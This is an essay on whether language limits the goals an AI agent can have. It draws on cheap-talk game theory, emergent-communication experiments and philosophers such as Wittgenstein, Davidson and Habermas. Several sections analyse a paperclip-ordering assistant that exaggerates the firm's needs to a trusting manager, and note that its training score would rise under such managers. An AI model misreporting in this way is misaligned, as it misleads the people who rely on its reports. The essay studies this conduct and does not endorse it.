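$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b,$$

so each interval is $4b$ wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width $w$, the widths of all $N$ intervals add up to $Nw+2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $w$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if

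$$2N(N-1)b<1.$$

For $b=0.05$, the left side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so the assistant can convey at most three different messages, however many different letters it can write. The cut-points are 0.133 and 0.467. The manager orders 67 boxes if the assistant reports a "small" need (below 133), 300 if "medium" (133 to 467), and 733 if "large" (above 467). The higher categories are wider because the assistant has an incentive to exaggerate the need.

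| Extra boxes the assistant wants | Most messages it can convey | Reduction in the manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 96% |
| 50 | 3 | 81% |
| 100 | 2 | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 27% |
| 250 or more | 1 | 0% |

The last column compares the manager's loss with her loss if she ignored the letters and ordered 500 boxes every time. If the assistant has only one possible message, sending it is no more useful than sending nothing. A small disagreement therefore removes most of the detail from the assistant's reports but much less of their value.

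The bias also hurts the assistant. A manager who draws the right conclusion from each message orders 500 boxes on average, which is the average need, so the assistant never gets its 50 extra boxes on average, however skilfully it writes. Its bias only makes her orders less accurate, which adds to both players' losses. Wolitzky shows that in this model both prefer whichever equilibrium conveys more information.

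Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected incorrect statements in part of the proof, but the theorem was right.

### A limit on belief

The model takes the difference between the two players' goals, $b$, as given, and allows it to be 0.25 or 25. An assistant that wants 250 extra boxes still writes good English and still has its goal, but it can't change what a wary manager orders by making claims she can't check. The result therefore limits what an agent with a divergent goal can tell such a listener, without restricting which goal the agent can have.

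Common interests affect whether developers can fit the assistant to its objective, in the sense of getting it to score well. The original paperclip assistant earns reward for every paperclip ordered, so it would prefer a larger order whatever the need. If one message led to larger orders than the others, the assistant would send it every time, and the manager would learn nothing from it. If developers trained the assistant only with managers who already understood this, all its messages would earn the same reward on average, and its score wouldn't rise.

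The assistant could escape this limit if it had more than cheap talk. Sobel distinguishes cheap talk from information that only an honest sender could provide, such as a reliable photograph of an empty shelf. He also discusses costly signals. For example, a firm with good products can offer a warranty that would ruin a firm with bad ones. An assistant with a budget could offer to buy back unused boxes, which would cost little if the need were real and a lot if it weren't. Under the right conditions, such signals can reveal everything the sender knows even when the two sides want different things, but the sender may have to waste money to be believed.

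### When interests overlap only a little

Even cheap talk can stay informative under more conflict of interest than the table suggests. Suppose the firm always needs 0, 250, 500 or 750 boxes, and the assistant wants the order to be 100 boxes more than the need. If the need is zero, a truthful report leaves the order 100 boxes below the assistant's ideal, while claiming 250 would put it 150 above. The assistant therefore does better by telling the truth, and exact reports are stable. If it wanted 188 extra boxes, it would exaggerate. Wolitzky points out that honesty in cases like this depends on the gaps between the possible needs, because the sender can't exaggerate by only a little.

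Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, showed that a long exchange of messages can improve the players' results for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. The cut-off of 250 boxes therefore applies only to a single message from the assistant, and a conversation may succeed beyond it.

Wolitzky's lecture includes a more striking case, in which a seller only wants to make a sale. She has two products, and the buyer will take at most one. The value to the buyer of each product, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller knows the products' values and tells him which is higher. If he believes her, he buys that product with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if she says nothing. Naming either product gives her the same chance of a sale, so she has no reason to lie, and the buyer can learn from what she says even though she doesn't care about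 his welfare.

But she has no reason to tell the truth either. If she secretly earned slightly more on one product, she might recommend it every time. Wolitzky therefore doubts that such results hold when the sender has small preferences that the receiver doesn't know about.

The manager might instead consult two assistants that both want the largest possible order. If she orders nothing whenever their reports disagree, neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. This works only if she believes that the need is zero when they disagree. There is also another stable outcome, in which both assistants could claim 1,000 boxes every day and she would learn nothing from either.

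These cases weaken the coordination objection, since agents' signals can carry information even if the agents don't share an overall purpose. The sender only has to gain, in some situations, from letting the receiver know something. For example, an assistant that wants endless orders and a manager who wants to save money may both want the delivery to go to the right address.

### Words that come with a meaning

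Unlike the storekeeper's flags, English words have meanings before the game begins. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, argues that this matters because incentives alone can't determine what a message means. In any equilibrium, both players could swap two messages throughout their strategies and do exactly as well, for example by using "surplus" for a shortage and "shortage" for a surplus. Blume concludes that without an existing language, players can't plausibly communicate right away, even if they want the same thing.

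A shared language also lets a sender say things that no one has said in that game before. Blume describes a test by the economist Joseph Farrell for when to believe such a message. The message is credible if the senders it describes would gain from having it believed and no other senders would. For example, if the assistant writes that the firm needs no paperclips, the manager can reasonably believe it, because an assistant that wants extra boxes would be unlikely to say so if the firm needed some.

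Blume distinguishes a message's meaning in the language from the information it conveys once players respond to their incentives. In his example, a sender, who is one of two types, can ask for any of three actions. One type wants the first action and asks for it. The other type would be better off if the receiver didn't know its type, and as the players think through each other's choices, it comes to make the same request. The request keeps its meaning in the language but no longer gives the receiver any information about the sender's type, so she responds with the third action, a safe compromise.

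An exaggerating assistant is in a similar position. When it writes that the firm needs 450 boxes, the sentence still means 450, even if an experienced manager reads it as evidence of 400. Millions of other people keep the meaning of "need" in place, so one dishonest correspondent can ruin its own credibility without ruining the word. Erosion of the language itself is a more realistic danger if a large share of the letters people read come from such assistants. (A liar may also depend on other people being mostly honest.)

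Real readers are also less wary than the manager in the model. In the experiments Blume reviews, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than equilibrium theory predicts, and senders inflated their claims in line with their bias. One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. At the next level, the sender adds her bias to the figure and the receiver subtracts it, and so on.

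Under the model, the assistant can convey nothing when its bias is 250 boxes. But if the need were 400 and the manager believed what she read, the assistant could write "650" and get exactly the order it wanted. A biased sender can convey far more to a trusting reader than the model allows, and can also exploit that reader. Developers who trained the assistant with trusting managers would therefore see its score rise. How much a divergent goal limits a language agent depends less on the nature of language than on how quickly readers discover that the agent has overstated the need.

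### Whether language is cooperative at all

The coordination objection also assumes that Lewis and Grice were right to put cooperation at the centre of language. Keiser argues that they mistook an idealised case, in which people pool information about the world, for the core of linguistic practice. Much speech consists of threats, propaganda and manipulation. She adds that philosophers from privileged groups could more easily treat hostile speech as an exception because they were less likely to face it systematically.

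Her alternative keeps Lewis's idea that a community's language rests on conventions, but it treats the essential function of language as directing other people's attention, for whatever social or political purpose the speaker has. How much people cooperate varies from one convention to another. The speaker's intentions may be hidden, and hearers can interpret speakers without assuming they are cooperative.

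For example, when a robber says "Give me your wallet", the victim understands him perfectly, although they want opposite things to happen to the wallet. Lewis could answer that both of them prefer the victim to understand, since a misunderstanding might get someone hurt. That is true, but they then share only an interest in identifying what the words are about, and we can infer almost nothing from it about either person's purposes.

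Keiser's account also requires coordination, because "wallet" can direct attention to a wallet only if speaker and hearer connect the word with the same kind of thing. If she is right, meaning depends on others, as the coordination objection assumes, but the objection's conclusion about goals doesn't follow. The paperclip assistant could have any purpose and still direct the manager's attention to an empty shelf. Lewis's account has more difficulty with deceptive assistants, but only if truthfulness and trust break down generally in a community.

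### Codes that agents invent for themselves

Researchers can watch meaning develop among artificial agents that start with no language but must communicate to complete a task. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) describes an early example, set in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain place, and could broadcast abstract symbols to the group. All the agents received the same reward, the sum of their individual rewards, so their interests were identical.

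The agents developed symbols for landmarks, other agents and actions such as "go to". A single agent had no need to communicate, pairs used one-word messages for simple tasks, and groups of three combined several words. When agents couldn't send symbols, they pointed, guided each other or pushed a blind agent towards its target.

A common reward was enough to produce communication, but not the sort of language the researchers wanted. Some agents repeated a single symbol with varying gaps, like Morse code, so the researchers penalized each utterance a little and encouraged speed. Others used one word for an entire instruction, so the researchers rewarded them for reusing words that were already popular. The agents' interests were identical throughout, so the form of a language depends not only on common interest but also on penalties, vocabulary and the surroundings.

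Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks that had never seen human text. They were looking for signs of self-reference, but their measurements also bear on where meaning comes from. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, and had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. At each of ten steps, it could send one of six symbols or stay silent. The agents shared a reward for the task, and in the main version each received a small penalty for speaking.

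Agents chose correctly for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without them, which is no better than chance. Wu and Xiao repeated the training ten times, and no two pairs arrived at the same code.

They then combined agents from different pairs. A symbol from an agent's own partner raised the probability the agent gave to the right state at the first opportunity from 0.33 to 0.80. A symbol from an agent in a different pair raised it by only 0.001 on average. In 51 of the 90 mixed combinations, communication made performance worse because the receiver interpreted the symbols using the wrong code. As in Lewis's game, the same symbol could be informative or misleading depending on who received it.

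The agents also learned to correct misunderstandings. Wu and Xiao showed each agent a copy of its last message and sometimes altered the copy. Seeing an altered copy made an agent more likely to speak again, by 36 percentage points at the first step, 16 at the second and 3 at the third. By the third step the partner usually knew the answer, so a correction was no longer worth the penalty for sending a message. Grice would have recognised this as cooperative behaviour, since the agents said more when their partners needed it and little when they didn't. They learned it from a shared reward and the penalty for talking, without a principle of cooperation to follow.

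Both experiments gave the agents a common reward, so they show that common interest can create meaning, but not what happens to an existing code when interests diverge. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) cites Noukhovitch and colleagues for the claim that agents can coordinate despite a reasonable amount of conflict. A language model also differs greatly from Wu and Xiao's agents, which could communicate usefully only with the partners they had trained with. The model can write to a manager it has never met because both already know English.

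### Whether aligning values requires language

According to the coordination objection, language needs some agreement between agents. LaCroix argues for a dependence in the other direction, that agents with complex aims can't robustly align their values without linguistic communication. If he is right, developers who want an AI system to share their purposes must be able to talk to it.

His main argument treats the problem as one of delegation. A principal, such as the manager, appoints an agent, such as the assistant, to act for her. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, an earlier draft, gives the example of a car owner whose mechanic says that several parts need replacing. The mechanic may want to run up the bill, but he can do so only because the owner knows less about cars. LaCroix generalises from such cases in four steps:

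1. Problems of delegation are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Aligning an AI system's values is a problem of delegation.
3. The more complex the missing information, the richer the means of communication has to be.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because people can combine words to specify what they want as exactly as they like.

He supports the first step with a result from economics. If the principal knows everything the agent knows, she can write a contract that makes the agent do what she would have done herself, even if their aims differ. Conversely, two agents with the same aims can fail for lack of information. Suppose the manager thinks of a number, and she and the assistant both win a prize if the assistant guesses it. They will probably lose unless she can tell the assistant the number.

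The number game shows why a helpful agent needs information. The contract result is less useful for AI, because a contract controls an agent only if the principal can offer and enforce rewards or penalties that matter to it. LaCroix notes that the result comes from an idealised model that may not apply to real interactions. He also discusses cases in which both sides know the facts but no court can verify them. The manager and the mechanic could both know that the brakes were fine, and she might still be unable to prove it and recover her money, however much the two of them talked.

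Sobel and Crawford's result is a harder test. If the assistant wants 250 extra boxes, a single message about the firm's need conveys nothing, whether it is one flag or ten pages of English. If the assistant wants 50 extra, three flags would convey as much as the whole language. The manager stays uninformed because the two lack a common interest, not because the signals are too limited. Language can't remove the difference in what they know unless their aims already partly agree, so it can't be what produces the agreement.

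LaCroix has a better case when information flows from the manager to the assistant. She usually has no reason to mislead the assistant about what she wants, and language lets her explain it quickly and precisely. He contrasts this with inferring someone's preferences from behaviour, which is slow and ambiguous. Words can be ambiguous too, as the manager's login showed, but she can answer questions about them. This helps an assistant that is already disposed to do what she wants, but an assistant that cares only about orders could understand "Buy only what we need" just as well and use it to write a more convincing letter.

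It is also unclear whether language is strictly necessary. Raters can shape a model's behaviour just by comparing its answers. LaCroix could reply that comparisons are too crude for complex values. That may be true, but his argument would then show only that language is extremely useful, a weaker claim he explicitly offers as a fallback. His evidence from human history doesn't show that language is necessary either. People pass on norms and values by talking, and language probably developed alongside cooperation. But parents and children also share a biology and depend on each other for years, so we can't tell how much of their success is due to language.

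He is pessimistic about existing language models because they learn the form of language without its meaning, which he thinks makes their output literally meaningless. But he allows that a merely functional understanding could solve some problems of unequal information. By that standard, current systems already meet part of his condition, since the agents that Arike and colleagues tested could act on a goal stated in a sentence.

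Even if LaCroix's claim is entirely correct, it doesn't support the view that language rules out harmful objectives. Language could be necessary for giving an agent good aims without preventing anyone from giving it bad ones. He says that language lets people communicate their goals to an arbitrary degree of specificity, which would be just as useful to a developer who wanted an assistant to cheat the manager.

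## Meaning as participation in shared practices

A robber and his victim can understand each other while wanting opposite things, so an argument from common interest is not enough to show that language limits an agent's goals. The shared-practice objection appeals instead to the standards of a practice, which apply whatever the speaker and hearer want from each other. The version below is a reconstruction that combines ideas from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein, Donald Davidson and Jürgen Habermas.

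1. Words mean what they do because of a shared practice.
2. To mean anything by words, a speaker must take part in that practice.
3. Taking part binds the speaker to norms, such as answering correction and telling the truth by default.
4. So no genuine speaker can have wholly arbitrary ends.

If this is right, the paperclip assistant can't both mean what it writes and care about nothing except orders.

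### Builders, rules and a diary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of four words for building stones. When the builder calls out "slab", the assistant brings one. The word works because the assistant has learned what to do when he hears it. Pointing at a slab and saying the word wouldn't have been enough to teach him, since he might have taken it as the name of a colour or a shape. Ludwig explains in *Davidson and Wittgenstein* that, for Wittgenstein, people give a word's meaning by showing how a community uses it, and the learner must already know a good deal about what words are for.

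Wittgenstein also asked what it is to follow a rule. To show why this is hard to answer, Saul Kripke later invented an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 would have given the same answers whether she meant addition or quus by "+". If she says she was following a further rule, such as "count the two heaps together", a sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Her tendency to give certain answers doesn't settle what she meant either, because people also tend to make mistakes.

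Kripke concluded that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus, and that the right answer is the one that agrees with her community's use. Ludwig thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, who held that people show that they grasp a rule by how they act on it, after others have trained them in a custom. On either reading, a person can think she is following a rule without following it, and whether she is following it depends on how other people use the word.

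Wittgenstein's example of a private diary supports the second premise. In the retelling in *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), someone writes the sign S whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else can check whether it is the same sensation, and her impression that it is the same can't serve as a check on itself. She therefore can't use S correctly or incorrectly. However, the example concerns signs that only one person could ever check, so it doesn't cover a hermit's word for a poisonous berry, which other people could check.

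### Davidson's two speakers

Davidson concluded that language is social by a different route. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker knowing nothing of her language or beliefs. The interpreter can't work out what her words mean without knowing what she believes, or learn what she believes without understanding her words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the solution is a principle of charity, by which he assumes that her beliefs are reasonably consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. If she makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit appears, he provisionally takes them to be about rabbits, and revises this guess as he hears more. He can't give up charity itself, however, because without it he could not interpret her at all.

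Charity restricts what a speaker can believe much more than what she can want. Suppose an interpreter meets an agent that gathers wire, bends it into paperclips and calls out before each delivery. He can work out what its words mean because it is mostly right about wire and acts sensibly given what it wants. Ludwig notes that the interpreter must find a speaker largely rational in action as well as in belief. This requires the agent's behaviour to make sense given some purpose, but other people need not share that purpose.

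In his later work, Davidson argued that even thought requires a second person. A child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her, but the table is only one link in a chain of causes that ends in her nerves. Davidson used the idea of triangulation to explain why her word is about the table and not about a pattern on her retina. The child finds tables similar, her teacher finds tables similar, and the teacher also finds the child's responses to tables similar. Lines drawn from each of them to the cause of their responses meet at the table. Davidson insisted that without a second creature, nothing would determine what the word is about, so the teacher does more than help an observer find out.

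If that is right, language may be necessary for having goals in the full sense. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) reports Davidson's 1982 argument that only a creature able to speak a language and interpret others has propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. On this view, an agent that could not interpret anyone would, strictly speaking, have no desires. But the argument doesn't determine which desires an agent that can interpret others may have.

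Davidson also came to reject the idea that speakers must share conventions. Suppose a tired storekeeper writes that he is down to his last two "bosses" of paperclips. The manager realises that he means boxes, and in that note "bosses" means boxes. On Davidson's view, the manager's understanding is enough for communication, although he granted that people can't manage without conventions in practice. He took the standard of correctness to be the speaker's intention to be understood in a certain way, which the speaker fails to meet if his hearer can't understand him as he intended. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls the social side of this theory unorthodox because it departs from the usual view that a community fixes what words mean.

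This disagreement matters for the objection because a speaker might pick up a great deal along with the words if meaning required the customs of a whole society. But if two people who interpret each other are enough, the practice could be shared by only two swindlers with their own code.

### What speakers owe each other

Ordinary conversation gives some support to the third premise. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, describe several theories of what speakers have to keep track of. In one, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, the information the speakers presume they share. In their example, Alice says she saw John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam. Alice then explains John was reading a novel. Speakers who never made or accepted corrections like this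 would soon misunderstand each other. Sterken and Kirkpatrick add that philosophers and linguists are far from agreeing on these matters, and that some explain communication without appealing to conversational norms.

The philosopher Robert Brandom makes the norms more demanding. As Fenoglio explains, on Brandom's account anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others keep score of what each speaker is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. If the assistant writes that stock is low, the manager may ask how it knows. She may also hold it to what follows from the claim, for example that the cupboard is nearly empty.

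The idea of truthfulness comes from Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get a result out of one another. He claimed that strategic speech depends on speech aimed at understanding. Boucher (2007) writes in *Wrong Turn* that for Habermas, argumentative claims presuppose beliefs about an objective, a social and a subjective world. A letter saying "Stock is low, so please order fifty boxes" therefore presents a fact about the cupboard, a request that the writer has the standing to make, and a sincere concern. If the letter is a lie, it works only because the manager takes it for an honest one.

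Habermas was mainly classifying types of interaction, and his claim is most plausible at that level. Deceptive letters can exist only where many people write honest ones, but that doesn't mean each deceiver must write honest ones too. Forgery similarly depends on genuine banknotes, which the forger doesn't have to print.

Davidson's norm offers even less support for truthfulness. The speaker's own intention sets the standard, so a liar who wants the manager to understand him as saying that stock is low meets it if the manager understands him that way.

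The word "binds" in the third premise can also mean two things. It can mean that other people can properly hold a speaker to a norm, as a tax binds people who evade it, or that she cares about complying. Brandom's account supports the first sense, since a liar has committed himself to what he said and his victim can accuse him of breaking that commitment. But the conclusion is about the speaker's ends, and a norm would affect what she wants only if it bound her in the second sense.

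### Four test cases

A fraudster who takes payment for 500 boxes of paperclips that don't exist uses "boxes" and "delivery" exactly as other people do. He also clears up misunderstandings about these words, such as a customer's belief that a box holds 1,000 clips rather than 100, because a confused buyer may not pay. He departs from the practice only by being untruthful about the delivery. A defender of the objection could say that he isn't taking part in the practice when he writes "Your order ships on Monday". But then he would mean nothing by the sentence, so he wouldn't have said anything false, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever lie.

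The fraudster breaks a norm, but a spy can follow nearly all of them. He may have grown up in the community he betrays, learned his first words there, and now correct his own children's mistakes. He may tell the truth about almost everything for thirty years, because nobody would trust an unreliable man with secrets. He means the same things by his words as his neighbours do, even though he aims to ruin his neighbours.

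The spy's neighbours could understand his ordinary talk even if his secret purpose were not recognisably human. Nearly every spy probably does have recognisably human ends and a loyalty acquired from some community, which says something about how people develop. But suppose this spy wanted, instead of a foreign power's victory, to reach a post from which he could turn the nation's steel into paperclips. If his neighbours found out, they would think him mad, but they wouldn't conclude that for thirty years they had misunderstood everything he said about the weather.

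One way to test whether meaning requires taking part in a practice is to imagine a woman who has lived alone since infancy and scratches a mark on trees whose berries make her ill. According to Ludwig, Wittgenstein thought that meaning something involves at least having learned a practice from others, which she hasn't. Davidson would say that nothing settles whether her mark is about the berries or the feeling in her stomach. He seems to have allowed that someone who had once communicated with others could still have a language when alone, but that exception wouldn't apply to her.

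The blog post *Triangulation* (2021) defends the solitary speaker against Davidson. It argues that Davidson assumes the two people in his triangle are thinkers and then asks how they manage to think about tables, so a solitary speaker deserves the same assumption. Davidson also relies on what the two people find it natural to group together, and it isn't obvious why one person's sense of what is natural wouldn't be enough. (A neurologist studying a dog might naturally pick out a nerve signal as the cause of its bark.) And if a solitary creature couldn't think about anything, it is hard to see how adding a second one would help. Ludwig has a related worry that finding things similar already involves thinking of them in a certain way, so triangulation can't explain how such thinking is possible.

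The woman can also discover mistakes on her own. If she eats from an unmarked tree and falls ill, she has reason to think she should have marked it. Davidson could fairly reply that leaving the tree unmarked was a mistake only if her mark already meant "makes me ill" and not, say, "has red berries". But the same doubt arises about two people who use the mark together, so it supports the blog post's position at least as much as his.

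Whether the woman has a language remains an open question, but neither answer implies a limit on goals. If she does, the second premise is false. If she doesn't, only those who have never learned from others lack a language, and that wouldn't exclude a language model, which has learned from the writing of millions of people.

Finally, imagine a community of agents that want nothing except more paperclips. They tell each other where to find steel and correct newcomers who confuse two grades of wire. They are truthful by default, because false reports would mean fewer paperclips. Such a community would satisfy the first three premises at least as well as a human one, even though its shared goal is as arbitrary as any philosophers have thought of.

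Their vocabulary would reflect that end. They would say a machine "needs" oil and use "promise" to arrange deliveries. They would have little use for a word like "cruel", but a member who studied human beings could learn to apply it, much as an anthropologist can learn which acts a society considers taboo without adopting the taboo. As the objection predicted, the agents take on some of the purposes their words serve, such as keeping track of what a task requires and being able to rely on one another, but these purposes are as useful for making paperclips as for any other goal.

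### A limit on communities

These cases show that a speaker's ends don't follow from the norms for using words. The norms affect how she pursues what she wants, just as traffic rules determine which side of the road drivers keep to and not where they are going. She may follow the norms because she values honesty, or because breaking them would get her caught. The practice continues either way, and it can survive some speakers who don't follow the norms.

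The practice can't survive an unlimited number of exploiters. Suppose that stock is low half the time, that honest correspondents report it correctly, and that exploiters always report a shortage. If 10% of correspondents are exploiters, a report that stock is low is true about 91% of the time. If half are, it is true 67% of the time. If all of them are, it is true 50% of the time, and the manager learns nothing from the letter. The early exploiters therefore do little damage, which is partly why exploiters benefit.

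Wittgenstein imagined a more extreme breakdown, in which an explorer meets people who seem to talk as they go about ordinary human activities. Their sounds matter, because if someone gags one of them, their actions fall into confusion, as ours would. But the explorer finds no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do, so he can't learn the language. Wittgenstein concluded that there isn't enough regularity to call it a language.

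A language would therefore be destroyed if everyone used its words irregularly. But everyone cannot regularly lie, because a speaker can say the opposite of what is true only where most people use the words to say what is true. If everyone in a community said "full" for low and "low" for full, as in Blume's example, the two words would have swapped meanings, and a newcomer who applied the principle of charity would interpret them correctly.

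The remaining objection applies only to whole communities. A community can't keep a language if all its members pursue an end that requires them to speak with no regard for how things are, or to ignore every correction. A lone saboteur could aim to stop anyone from ever learning anything from anyone again, but if a whole community acted on that aim, it would soon have no language to act with. Very few ends are like this. The limit also doesn't depend on whether an end is decent, since a community devoted to conquering its neighbours would have every reason to keep its reports accurate.

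A developer who trains one assistant is far from this limit, because everyone else's use keeps the assistant's words in place.

### Responding to norms and owning them

So far the discussion has treated the assistant as a speaker, which many philosophers would dispute. Recent work is divided on whether language models take part in human practices or only reproduce the patterns those practices leave in text.

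Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models already take part in linguistic practice. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and then says that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town instead. It took up a question, repaired a misunderstanding and adjusted to a correction. Leighton thinks that these abilities are the core of linguistic practice on any theory, and that further requirements, such as having the right kind of intentions, come from particular theories of meaning.

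Leighton doesn't think models are speakers in the full sense, though. He distinguishes responding to norms (norm-sensitivity) from owning them (norm-responsibility). A system responds to a norm if it adjusts its behaviour when it breaks the norm. An agent owns a norm if it recognises itself as bound by it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can be accountable for them. When a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model will agree and apologise, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. He takes this as a sign that the model never revised a commitment.

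Forgetting a correction is weak evidence of not owning it, since people forget too. Leighton anticipates that developers could add memory, and answers that retrieving an old statement isn't the same as standing by it. The system would have to recognise earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. But an assistant that kept a file of its promises, checked it before writing each letter and explained every change of mind would do much of this, at least outwardly. It is unclear whether Leighton would consider that enough. He says that better training won't turn a tool into an agent, because the difference is conceptual, but he also limits his analysis to current kinds of model.

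*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, a short conference paper, also treats meaning as participation, locating it in conversations between people and AI systems rather than in the model's inner layers. It draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who thought that an organism could take part in a language game by making moves because of the system of the game, without being able to talk about its rules. The paper adds that the players will typically share the aim of understanding what they are discussing. That reasonably describes most chatbot conversations, but an assistant rewarded for orders would pursue understanding only as far as it led to orders, and the manager would find their conversation just as intelligible.

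Fenoglio starts from much the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. He describes people's exchanges with models as asymmetric communication, in which only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and a model's output counts as a claim or a reason only because people take it up as one. He argues that making a commitment requires standing, a position in which others can challenge and penalise the speaker, and that no ability can supply it. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which models described tendencies they had acquired in training, or showed a limited and unreliable awareness of their own internal states. He argues that these results reveal causal connections inside the model, and that no behaviour could amount to standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

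Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, also deny that current models are linguistic agents in the way people are. Following the enactive tradition in cognitive science, they treat language as something people do together rather than something a dataset could contain. They argue that linguistic agency requires a body, participation in shared activity, and precariousness, meaning that the speaker is always at some risk of breaking down and must act to prevent it. On this view, playing with a baby who can't yet talk is closer to the most basic form of language than producing grammatical sentences is. They grant one similarity, that people and models both depend on language that is public, shared and historical.

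This account comes closer than the others to connecting meaning with ends. If only creatures with something at stake can speak, every genuine speaker has at least one end that isn't arbitrary, namely to continue existing. But fraudsters and spies share that end and still deceive people. Language models aren't speakers by this standard, so the requirement doesn't limit the objectives they can be fitted to.

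Another possibility is that models take part in shared practices imperfectly. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) suggest that the design of current models may fundamentally limit how well they can keep track of a conversation's context. For example, a fixed prompt is a poor substitute for a context that two speakers build up together. How well models take part is a matter of degree, and developers can work on improving it.

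The dispute over participation is hard to settle because Leighton and Fenoglio agree about most of what models do. Both accept that models respond to correction and deny that models own commitments, but they disagree about whether responding is enough to count as taking part. The answer makes little difference to the question of objectives. If taking part requires owning norms, current models don't take part, and an argument about genuine speakers doesn't apply to them. If it requires only responding to norms, models do take part, but developers can train this behaviour alongside almost any objective. For example, they could train a paperclip assistant to thank the manager for every correction while pursuing only orders.

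Speaking and wanting are even more separate on Fenoglio's account. A change in the law could in principle give an assistant standing as a speaker overnight, without altering any of its weights. The assistant would still steer towards the same things, so its status as a speaker could not have determined its goal. Fenoglio would object to saying it has a goal at all, because he thinks people who credit models with goals project a feature of human practice onto a machine. He may be right about goals for which someone is answerable. But if a goal is just what a system steers towards, Brown and Young's maze agents had goals without any language, and a manager with a warehouse full of unwanted paperclips would have reason to care about the assistant's goal in that sense.

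Models may also form practices with each other. Fenoglio cites work by Ashery and colleagues in which conventions emerged among interacting language models, and he argues that such conventions become norms only when people adopt them at some stage of oversight. His claim is plausible for models that merely settle on the same word, but much less plausible for a group of agents that corrected one another's usage and stopped listening to members that sent false reports. If such a group counted as a community, the limit on communities would apply to it, and its members could still share almost any end, including making paperclips.

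## What connects a model's words to the world

A language model could follow every norm of conversation and still have learned its words from text alone. People learn the word "paperclip" partly by handling paperclips, while a model learns which words usually appear near that word. *Grounding* is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about. Without grounding, an assistant that writes "We are short of paperclips" may not have said anything about paperclips, and it is hard to see how training could give the assistant a goal about them.

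### The octopus on the cable

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a system that knows no human language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why language models seem to be in the same position. A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The vector for "paperclip" may end up close to the one for "stapler", but that only relates the vectors to each other, not to actual paperclips or staplers.

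A well-known version of the objection comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself, using only these patterns. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved.

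Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story without this failure, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the castaways might never notice the change, but the octopus's messages still seem to have only the meaning the castaways read into them. This makes the objection harder to test. People can notice when an octopus fails to explain catapults, but if it answers everything well, they can't tell from its messages that the messages lack meaning.

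Giving a model pictures or a body wouldn't automatically connect its words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it would have learned these links from other people's lives, much as a language model learns from other people's sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that links to sensory data are different from *referential grounding*, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, and that the octopus problem is about referential grounding.

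### Whether meaning requires intentions

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also rely on intentions, and their argument has two premises:

1. A speaker's words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

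It follows that the outputs of language models mean nothing. To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If they are right, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the context favoured the other kind.

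They then extend the argument to words in general. Words get their meanings from convention, and conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada, so the speaker's intention must determine which convention she is following. She can intend only what she has reason to think her audience will recognise, so she can't mean just anything.

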